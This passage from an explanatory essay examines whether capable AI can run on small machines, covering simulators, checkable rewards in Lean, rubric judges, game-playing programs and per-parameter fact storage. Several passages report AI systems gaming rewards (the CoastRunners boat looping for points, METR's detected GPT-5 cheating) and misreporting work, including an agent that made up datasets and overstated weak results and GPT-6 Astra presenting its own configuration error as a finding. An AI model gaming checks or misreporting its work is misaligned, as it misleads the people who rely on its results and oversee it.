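2. Without cheap practice, no program becomes both strong and small.
3. Many of the tasks that general AI must handle have no simulator.
4. So general AI won't be both strong and small.

Premise 3 is true today, although sandboxes cover a growing share of computer work. Premise 1 is roughly true if an approximate simulator counts. Premise 2 is the weak one, because how a program acquired a skill is a separate question from how much computing the finished skill takes.

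A small network can become strong by imitation alone. Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a network of ten layers and perhaps under 3 million parameters, trained only to imitate recorded expert games, will probably beat most human players without any search. The network doesn't need a simulator in training or in play. The recorded games had to come from a player that had practised, but that player could be a person or a much larger program in a data centre.

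Practice makes a network of a given size more capable. The humanoid robot first learned by copying a hand-written control program, and its success rate levelled off at 67%, even with more demonstrations. Practice in the simulator raised this to 83% without enlarging the network. A developer who can't give a program much practice may therefore have to accept a weaker program or build a larger one, but this doesn't rule out a small program.

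When a finished program uses a simulator for lookahead, the simulator explains the program's small size more directly. Braun's chess network plays far better with search than without it, with the same number of parameters. The extra strength comes from working out the consequences of moves instead of storing them. A chess program on a phone includes the complete rules of chess and applies them millions of times a second. A program for a task with no simulator can't save memory this way and has to rely more on what it has stored.

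Coding agents can similarly run a program to see what it does and correct it before handing it over. This is much slower than trying a chess move, but it means the agent needs to store less about how each piece of software behaves.

For ordinary language, having a simulator isn't enough. Adding a word to a text is as exact as moving a chess piece and takes as little computing, but the new text doesn't show whether the argument is right or how the reader will respond. According to Jang, search is also harder in language because AlphaGo's search counts how often it has tried each move, whereas a language model will almost never produce the same line of thought twice. Jang expects mathematics to suit this kind of search better than business negotiation, because a mathematician can go back to an earlier step and try another path.

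### Human records and learned models as substitutes

Recorded human text can replace much of the early practice. People have written down the results of their trial and error, and a language model can learn from these records without repeating the work. Kourabi and Patel note that this early stage of training had the whole internet to draw on, while nobody has yet built a comparable collection of tasks for practice. But text mostly records what people did and rarely what would have happened if they had acted differently, whereas a simulator can compute the outcome of any action.

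Records and practice therefore work best together. In the humanoid experiment, when the robot had first copied only 5,000 demonstrations, practice raised its success rate from 40% to at most 42%. After 150,000 demonstrations, the same method raised it from 67% to 83%. The robot can learn from practice only if it sometimes succeeds. Developers of language models face the same constraint, and several told Barber and Denain that they want tasks a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time.

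Learned world models are a more ambitious substitute. Like MuZero's networks, they predict what will happen next, but for settings such as a computer desktop or a kitchen table, where no complete rules exist. They are probably least reliable in situations that were rare in their training data, and a program that practises inside one may learn to exploit its mistakes. Hickok notes that released models for robotics often predict success for attempts that failed. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026), a robot arm used a model that predicts future camera images as well as movements. The model trained only on simulated data, and the arm succeeded in 35% of 40 real trials. It did better than a standard method trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations per task, but still failed in most trials.

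A program that uses a learned model for lookahead must also store that model. This added little burden in Go, where MuZero did less computation per position than AlphaZero. But the rules of Go are short, and a model of how customers, colleagues or unfamiliar software behave must store much more.

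## Results a machine can check

A simulator computes what happens next, but a program in training also needs a score for what it did. A checkable reward is a training signal that a machine can compute reliably, such as a win, a passed test or a verified proof. Board games supply both a simulator and a checkable reward, because their rules determine the next position and who has won. Other fields often supply only one. A proof checker checks whether every step of a finished proof follows, so it supplies a reward but doesn't predict anything. A flight simulator computes how an aircraft responds to its controls and can register a crash, but an instructor still has to judge whether the crew handled an emergency sensibly.

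Much of the recent progress in mathematics involves Lean, a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Taylor (2026) calls it the most popular such language among mathematicians in *Lean for the working mathematician*. Lean can also display what is left to prove after each step, much as a board shows the position, and its creator, de Moura (2026), presents theorem proving as a game in his talk *Lean*. In self-play, an equally strong opponent keeps supplying problems of about the right difficulty, but theorem proving has no opponent, so the statements to prove have to come from somewhere else.

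### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers starts with a language model that has already learned from text. One common version repeats these steps:

1. The training system gives the model a problem that comes with a check, such as a known final number, a set of tests for a piece of code, or a theorem stated in Lean.
2. The model writes a group of attempts, perhaps 16. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
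3. The check gives each attempt a reward *r* of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
4. The system subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, which gives the attempt a weight *A*.
5. Training adjusts the parameters to increase Σ *A* log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the attempt. Tokens from passing attempts become more likely, and tokens from failing attempts less likely.

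If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt has a weight of 0.75 and each failing one −0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers want tasks that the model already solves occasionally. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one success, compared with only about one group in 600 if the chance is 0.01%.

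When a machine can check results, a model can learn without anyone writing out solutions. It can keep any method that passes the check, including one that nobody has used before, whereas a model that only imitates recorded solutions has trouble getting far beyond the people who wrote them.

### When the check is wrong

The same freedom causes trouble when the check doesn't measure what the developer wants, because training makes whatever passes the check more likely. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed a high score would mean a good race. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the course, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players. The simulator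 was exact and the game added up the points correctly, but the points didn't measure how well the program raced.

Language models do similar things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had an AI system review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the review detected many cases of cheating.

Even rare errors in a check matter when the task is hard. Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts. If the model solves half of its problems, about 1% of rewarded attempts are wrong. If it solves only 1% of them, about half of rewarded attempts are wrong, and training reinforces the wrong attempts as much as the correct ones. The share of wrong attempts among those rewarded then tends to grow, because the model learns to make more of the mistakes that the check misses.

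Lean comes close to removing this problem for proofs. De Moura points out that Lean relies on a small trusted core and that other programs can independently check an exported proof. Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, but a more common problem is that the theorem is stated incorrectly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The statement in the code is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it can pass, so a model in training would only waste its attempts. An error that made a hard theorem trivial would be worse, because the model would be rewarded for a trivial proof.

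A person still has to check the statement, which can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. According to Xena, the definitions needed to state the theorem take up around 5,600 lines of code.

### What checking has made possible in mathematics

In July 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, with 35 points out of 42. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each gone at least a decade without progress on the main result. In October it released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. It has since retracted three manuscripts, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

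Of 290 theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code never states the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but Lean has confirmed only an intermediate result. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Xena suspects that the company released the collection before some of the formal versions were complete.

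Other developers have made similar progress. Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that Axiom's program has produced complete, machine-checked proofs for open research problems in roughly 24 hours without help. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry about the quality of hurried formal libraries but describe AI as "remarkably good at proving theorems". Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to check their own papers.

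Easy checking probably explains part of this progress. Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI capabilities and found one on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can easily verify answers. But AI companies also chose to focus on these two fields, and both have large written records to learn from, so this finding can't isolate the effect of easy checking.

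### Work that people have to judge

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but object that most attempts to measure progress toward it use tasks where success is easy to verify.

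Part of their evidence comes from an experiment that all three helped run. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

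The agent did all the engineering without human help, but its papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It tested reasonable ideas on small datasets, some of which it had made up, and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. It abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of its money for model use. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But their complaints about data and reasoning are hard to explain as a matter of taste.

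Epoch AI ran a broader test on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and made one attempt per task with no human help. People marked the work against the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment.

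In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgment even though its code ran and would have passed an automatic test. It set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six newer models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, which relies heavily on tasks that are easy to grade. This gap suggests that performance on checkable tasks is a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

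It is less clear that the gap is growing. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points in a month. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare AI's work on real freelance projects with a paid professional's. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Agents can also complete long, messy tasks when the goal is clear. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), one built a simple iPhone app and published it on Apple's App Store, needing help only once, when it lost track of where it had stored some credentials. AI's open-ended work is improving from a low level, while the hardest checkable problems have moved from school contests to open research questions in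 about a year.

### Judging by model and rubric

In fields without a proof checker, an expert can write a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as whether a conclusion follows from the data, and a language model can check each attempt against it. The share of criteria met then serves as the reward, and the rest of the training works as before. If language models judge well enough, nearly all office work can be checked this way.

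Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers are useful. Kirgis and colleagues had their agent send its drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the faults that human graders later found. None of the reviews, across dozens of revisions, recommended acceptance. This doesn't show that the reviewers could recognise a good paper, because every draft was bad, but finding the same specific faults is harder than rejecting everything. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing findings, so in this case it had enough criticism but lacked better ideas.

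A model judge could also be quite unreliable and still match human judges. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Other results are less encouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models fell short of human performance when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In Epoch's November test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This bias would be particularly harmful in a training signal, because training a model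 with a judge like itself would reinforce the model's existing habits.

A rubric also has to capture what makes the work good. The work in Epoch's October test scored 65% on average, but every piece would have needed revision or been rejected if an employee had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that models may have earned their marks on the easier criteria. A model trained on such a score could keep improving on those criteria without producing anything usable. If a rubric had required only that the pilot experiment report a clear finding, GPT-6 Astra would have earned credit for its mistake.

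A judge that does well on ordinary work may still do badly in training. Accuracy tests use answers that nobody wrote to deceive the judge, whereas training gradually moves a model toward whatever the judge wrongly accepts. Apart from the occasional bug, the proof checker Lean can withstand millions of attempts to get a false proof past it, but a language model grading an essay has many more weaknesses. Rubrics extend checking to open-ended work, but the reward they provide is much less reliable than a win at chess.

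### Reachable and cheap to run

Checking results by machine can make it possible to train a model in a skill, but the model may still need a lot of computing power to use that skill. The proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that checking makes such training possible, but almost no evidence that it lets the trained model run on little computing power, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of the model behind the October manuscripts.

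According to Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI releases, OpenAI put the cost of the August results at less than $2,000 for each of the ten problems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* gives roughly $2,000 for all ten together. Neither figure includes problems on which the model failed. Even the higher figure is low for a research result, but it is the price of renting time on a data centre's machines and doesn't show that the model would fit on anything smaller.

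A check can reduce running compute more directly if it is still available when the finished model is in use, because the model can then try repeatedly until an attempt passes. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt and *p* its chance of success. If the attempts are independent and checking costs nothing, the expected cost of a solution is

*c*/*p*.

Suppose a large model uses 1 unit of computing power per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a small one uses 0.02 units and succeeds 5% of the time. If a machine can check the answers, the large model needs an average of 1.25 units per solution and the small one only 0.4. Without a check, the small model would be almost useless, because nobody could tell which of its 20 answers was right. Trying more possibilities makes up for the small model's limited knowledge, much as search does for a small chess network.

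The exchange stops working when *p* gets very small. At a success rate of 0.1%, the same small model would need 20 units per solution, and on some problems it will never succeed however often it tries. Checking an answer can also take far more computing power than recognising checkmate, which a chess program on a phone can do in a tiny fraction of a second. When a mathematician tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem on a personal machine, the machine quickly ran out of memory. Xena reports that the check succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

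Small models have done well on short problems with checkable answers. One standard test is the AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. On this narrow test, small models reached the frontier's earlier scores within four to eight months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 45% of the 2024 problems in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a model with about 7 billion parameters, trained by distillation from its much larger R1, that solved 56%. By August 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with 4 billion parameters, solved 81% of the 2025 problems, slightly more than the 79% of the full o1, released eight months earlier. A model with 4 billion parameters fits in 2 to 3 gigabytes of memory when stored at reduced precision, so a recent phone can hold it.

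Coding was harder to fit into a small model than mathematics. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model kept about 70% of R1's score on the AIME but only 57% of its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that software grades automatically. Part of the difference is because DeepSeek built the small model on one that already specialised in mathematics. Both tests are fully checkable, so checkability can't explain the difference.

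Results on longer tasks support the same conclusion. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity, and Mantell and Stewart place it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are not necessarily small. In Epoch's October test, they struggled even on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the leading closed models did best. The result of a data analysis at Epoch may be just as easy to check as the answer to a contest problem. But the contest problem states everything the solver needs in a few lines, while the analysis requires the model to find and keep track of files, tools and conventions.

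## Small states and short rules

A board position takes even less space to store than a contest problem. Each of a chessboard's 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, six for each side. With 13 possibilities per square, the board takes at most 64 × log₂ 13 ≈ 237 bits, or about 30 bytes. A few more bits record whose turn it is and which special moves are still allowed. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so it takes at most 361 × log₂ 3 ≈ 572 bits.

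Plain text usually takes 8 bits per character. If an English word averages six characters, including the space after it, and a line of code averages 40, ordinary office and coding material compares with the boards like this:

| Input | Size in bits | Multiple of the chessboard |
|---|---|---|
| Chess position | 237 | 1 |
| Go position | 572 | 2.4 |
| Contract of 2,000 words | 96,000 | 400 |
| Program of 100,000 lines | 32 million | 135,000 |

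The figures for text are too high because text is repetitive. Even compressed to one bit per character, the contract would still take 50 times as much space as the chessboard. The board figures are also too high because they allow for impossible positions, such as a chessboard with 64 kings.

Larger inputs raise running compute directly. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads:

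operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

One recent chess network reads a position as 77 tokens. A coding agent using a network of the same size would need about 1,300 times as much computation to read 100,000 tokens of files and test results.

### What the size of a state leaves out

A state of *n* bits can take up to 2^*n* forms, so even a small board can have an enormous number of positions, up to 10^71 in chess and 10^172 in Go by the bounds above. A program only has to process the current position and the ones it searches.

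A game with short rules can still have a large state. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players grow armies on a grid and try to capture each other's base. Its rules take about a minute to learn, according to Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, but its state is much larger than that of a Go board. The grid has up to 529 cells. If no army exceeds 1,000 units, each cell needs about 13 bits to record its type, owner and army size, so the whole grid needs about 7,000 bits. StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, also has a large state, but its rules are long because each of its many kinds of unit has its own speed, range, cost and abilities.

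Hidden information can also make a game hard even when its state takes little memory to store. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a board with 92 usable squares and tries to deduce where the opponent has put the flag. Each player can choose from about 1.4 × 10^33 arrangements. Storing the opponent's choice takes only 110 bits, but no program can go through all the possibilities. In two-player Texas hold'em, by contrast, a player who has just seen their own two cards has to consider only 1,225 possible hands for the opponent.

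Large numbers quoted for games don't always measure the same thing. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives Stratego an estimated 10^535 possible game states. That figure probably counts the ways a game can unfold, since 92 squares with 25 possibilities each allow only about 10^129 arrangements of the pieces.

### Facts that follow from the rules

The short rules of chess matter more than the size of the board. A page of rules determines every truth about chess, including whether White can force a win from any given position. Anyone with the rules and enough computing power can work out any of these truths. A chess program can therefore either store an answer or save memory by calculating it when needed.

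Endgame tables are an extreme case of storage. They list the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. A program builds one by working backwards:

1. It marks every position in which the player to move is checkmated as lost.
2. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It marks a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
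4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws.

The widely used Syzygy chess endgame tables take about 1 gigabyte for positions with up to five pieces, 150 gigabytes for six and 17 terabytes for seven. A program of less than a megabyte can generate them all, so it contains the same information in less than a ten-millionth of the space. A phone can't hold the seven-piece tables, but its chess program doesn't need them to play better than any human.

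Replacing calculation with a stored table, or a table with calculation, can be impractical. A table for the whole of chess would need an entry for each of roughly 10^44 legal positions, far more than anyone could store. But some seven-piece endings take more than 500 moves to win, and a program searching forward from the start of one would never reach the checkmate. The win can be derived in principle, but a program on a small machine needs the table or has to rely on an estimate.

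Contingent facts can't be derived from rules. The question "When was Sheffield Football Club founded?" takes 328 bits as plain text, fewer than a Go position, but a program can't calculate the answer, 1857. Somebody had to record the date, and the program has to store it or look it up.

Storing *k* unrelated contingent facts, each with *m* equally likely answers, takes at least *k* log₂ *m* bits. The founding years of a million clubs, spread evenly over 128 years, would need 7 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. So contingent facts don't by themselves make a program large. How much memory a general model needs depends on how many such facts its work requires and on how efficiently networks store them, which researchers have measured.

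Most work involves both derivable and contingent facts. One can derive what a program does from its code and inputs, but what the customer wanted it to do is contingent. A tax calculation follows from the tax rules, but the rules are contingent and run to thousands of pages.

### Grandmaster chess without search

Most chess programs rely heavily on calculating sequences of moves. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play without doing this. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict these evaluations. The resulting program scores each legal move once and plays the best, without considering the opponent's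 replies.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against humans, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2,299. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, so neither can be compared directly with Kasparov's 2,850. In one test, the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, although only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data, so it hadn't simply memorised them.

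Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero's network with and without search:

| Program | Parameters | Search | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 9 million | No | 2,025 |
| Medium transformer | 136 million | No | 2,259 |
| Large transformer | 270 million | No | 2,299 |
| AlphaZero, scoring each legal move once | 27.6 million | No | 1,992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 lines of play per move | 27.6 million | Yes | 2,470 |

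Making the transformer 15 times larger added 234 points, and then doubling its size added only about 40. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero with no extra parameters. The transformers and AlphaZero were trained differently, which confounds comparisons between them, but AlphaZero with search still finished well ahead of a transformer with ten times as many parameters.

The large transformer also takes a lot of compute to run. By the formula above, reading 79 tokens (the position, the move and one extra token) for each of about 30 legal moves takes roughly 1.3 trillion operations. Stockfish 8 needs about 320 million per move to play at Kasparov's level, or 4,000 times fewer. Storing more in a network can raise running compute as well as memory, because the network uses nearly all of its parameters each time it runs, whether or not they matter to the position.

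Stored patterns sometimes beat calculation. In a chess fortress, the weaker side has arranged its pieces so that the opponent can't make progress. A search may still count the opponent's extra rook as an advantage, even though the rook will never win anything. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that correctly evaluated such a position as a draw and found the only move that kept the draw.

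### Hidden information on a small board

The computing power needed for Stratego AI has fallen despite the game's hidden information, but in 2022 it looked as if it might not. That year, DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the game by self-play alone. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that there were too many possible hidden arrangements for any existing search technique, so DeepNash used no search. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site.

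Three years later, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) reported in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that their program had reached a "vastly superhuman level" for a few thousand dollars. Earlier efforts costing millions had fallen short of the top human players. The new program searches while it plays, so search was possible in Stratego but had needed better methods. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* records a 20-game series in which the program won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 against a four-time world champion, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, adds that the system also beat top human players at other strategic games with different rules.

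Fog of War chess allows a closer comparison, because it uses the ordinary board and pieces but hides part of the board from each player. Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this variant, almost three decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov at ordinary chess. Hiding part of a small board evidently made the game much harder for programmers, though some of the delay must be because far more people worked on ordinary chess.

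Hidden information turned out to be manageable partly because a program doesn't have to store it in advance. In Stratego, the location of the opponent's flag can't be derived from the rules, but it changes with every game, so there is nothing to memorise. The program instead needs a good strategy for playing without knowing the location, and that strategy can in principle be derived from the rules. Any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has an equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies, usually involving some randomness, such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Whatever the opponent does, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy will do at least as well on average as any strategy can guarantee. Computing such a strategy exactly for Stratego is far beyond any computer.

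### Larger states and longer rules

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are harder tests because their states are large and each side sees only part of the map, though both games have an exact simulator and a clear winner. If each unit's type, position, health and orders take perhaps 100 bits to record, describing a StarCraft II battle with 400 units takes around 40,000 bits, about as much as three pages of plain text.

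DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar learned first from human games and then by playing in a league of programs, some of which specialised in finding weaknesses in the others. It reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with each of the game's three races and was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). The league had 12 agents, each trained on 32 of Google's third-generation chips for 44 days. That is 46 chip-years, or at most 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, based on the chips' peak speed. AlphaZero's training for Go took about 41 chip-years, though on older chips, so AlphaStar's much larger state didn't require a vastly larger training run. But AlphaStar started from human games and didn't reach the level of the very best players.

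*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates that repeating AlphaStar's training would cost an independent researcher about $3.2 million, not counting failed experiments. This is probably too high, because the calculation assumes a price of $8 an hour for each chip, when that was the price of a unit containing four chips. The corrected estimate is about $800,000.

OpenAI estimated that training its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. The developers changed the program repeatedly during that run. They then trained a new one from scratch with the final design, which took about 150 petaflop/s-days and won more than 98% of its games against the original. Most of the first run's compute therefore went to working out the design, but even the second run needed far more compute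 than a desktop computer could supply.

| Game | State | Earlier program | Later, cheaper program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Small, fully visible | ELF OpenGo: 74 GPU-years | KataGo: 1.4 GPU-years, stronger |
| Stratego | Small, partly hidden | Millions of dollars, below the top humans | A few thousand dollars, far above them |
| Dota 2 | Large, partly hidden | OpenAI Five: 770 petaflop/s-days | Second run: 150 petaflop/s-days, stronger |
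| StarCraft II | Large, partly hidden | AlphaStar: 46 chip-years | None of clearly equal strength |

### Has anyone matched them on a small machine?

No well-known program trained on a small machine matches AlphaStar or OpenAI Five. In StarCraft II, *TStarBot-X* (2020) may come closest. It describes a program that used orders of magnitude less compute than AlphaStar and played competitively against expert humans. The program has no official rank because its developers had no access to the ranking system. They found that a faithful copy of AlphaStar's methods failed at the smaller scale, and they needed several new techniques, including hand-written rules to guide the program's choices. A smaller project, *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021), produced programs that took several days to train and could compete with only some of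 the game's built-in opponents.

This might mean that large, partly hidden states resist shrinking, or that few people have tried. Results from Generals.io support the second explanation. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network of 15.35 million parameters for seven days on four GPUs, using only wins and losses as the reward and no human games. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly tables during a two-month trial. It could run on a laptop processor at the game's pace of one move every half second.

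Much of this was possible because Straka and colleagues could write their own simulator. It runs entirely on a GPU and computes up to 42.8 million turns a second. At that speed, simulating the 260 billion steps of training would take under two of the 672 GPU-hours available, leaving almost all the compute for choosing moves and learning from them. StarCraft II runs on a commercial engine that outside researchers can't rewrite this way, and both it and Dota 2 would take far more work to copy than a game whose rules can be explained in a minute.

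These obstacles also discourage people from trying. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a much simpler game called CodeCraft, in which matches last 5 minutes instead of 50 and there are 10 to 100 times fewer objects to observe. Connecting a learning program to it also took far less work. By contrast, the large reductions in computing power for Go and chess came after years of effort by volunteers who could download the code, improve it and measure the result.

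*TStarBot-X* is evidence that StarCraft II is also hard in itself, since a well-equipped team tried the standard methods and they failed. But one such attempt in 2020 is a poor guide to what is possible now. In Stratego, expensive programs fell short for years before a small team succeeded on a modest budget. The lack of a cheap AlphaStar is therefore only weak evidence that large states prevent shrinking. That evidence also concerns training rather than running the finished agent, which DeepMind said in 2019 ran on a single desktop GPU.

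None of these games tests whether a program can shrink if it needs a great many facts that could have been different. A StarCraft II player has to know how much damage each unit does, which a designer chose, but there are only a few thousand such numbers and they are the same in every match. A program that answers questions about history, medicine and local regulations needs facts that no game's rules supply.

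## Knowledge that has to be stored

A language model that can't look anything up has to store in its parameters every fact it needs but can't derive from a rule. If each parameter can hold only a few bits, these facts set a minimum size for a general model that a better algorithm can't reduce.

### Bits per parameter

To measure storage, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented people. A program gave each person a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and described them in English sentences with varied wording. Leaving names aside, there are about 2.1 × 10^14 possible combinations, so one person's details amount to log₂(2.1 × 10^14) ≈ 47.6 bits. After training, a network has stored

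people × (47.6 − *u*) bits,

plus some bits for the names. Here *u* is the uncertainty about a person's details that remains in the network's predictions. It is 0 if the network always gives the right answer and 47.6 if it does no better than chance.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters. The networks that stored the most held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3, regardless of how many layers they had or how wide the layers were. Facts about ten million people, including their names, come to about 516 million bits, and a network needs roughly 290 million parameters to learn them almost perfectly. The network could use these facts to answer questions, not just recite the sentences it had seen.

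The networks stored 2 bits per parameter only when training presented each fact 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, they stored 1 bit. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, they stored one-twentieth as much about people who appeared 100 times. Putting a marker similar to a web address in front of the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. So 2 bits is close to the best that these networks can do, and they probably store rare facts from the web much less efficiently.

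Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained networks on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it held 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits of information. A network that has memorised a sequence predicts it well, and a compression program can use those predictions to encode the sequence in fewer bits. The number of bits saved measures how much the network has memorised. As the researchers added sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The networks were small, with at most 20 million parameters.

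The two figures probably differ because continuing a random sequence is a simpler task than answering a question about a person, which requires the network to find the right fact from a name and to learn some English. For facts, 2 bits is the more relevant figure.

Even at the higher rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can store only 29 billion bits. If it trains on 15 trillion tokens, as one recent model of that size did, that is about one bit for every 500 tokens. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, and then began to learn patterns that many passages share.

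### What fits on a gaming card

A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. If each parameter takes 8 bits, the card holds at most 24 billion parameters, which can store about 48 billion bits of facts. That is enough for the details of a billion of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fill less than a third of that capacity.

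Developers often train a model at 16 bits per parameter and then round the parameters to save memory. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how this affects stored facts:

| Bits per parameter | Parameters that fit in 24 GB | Facts stored per parameter | Facts stored in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 billion | 2 bits | 24 billion bits |
| 8 | 24 billion | 2 bits | 48 billion bits |
| 4 | 48 billion | 0.7 bits | 34 billion bits |

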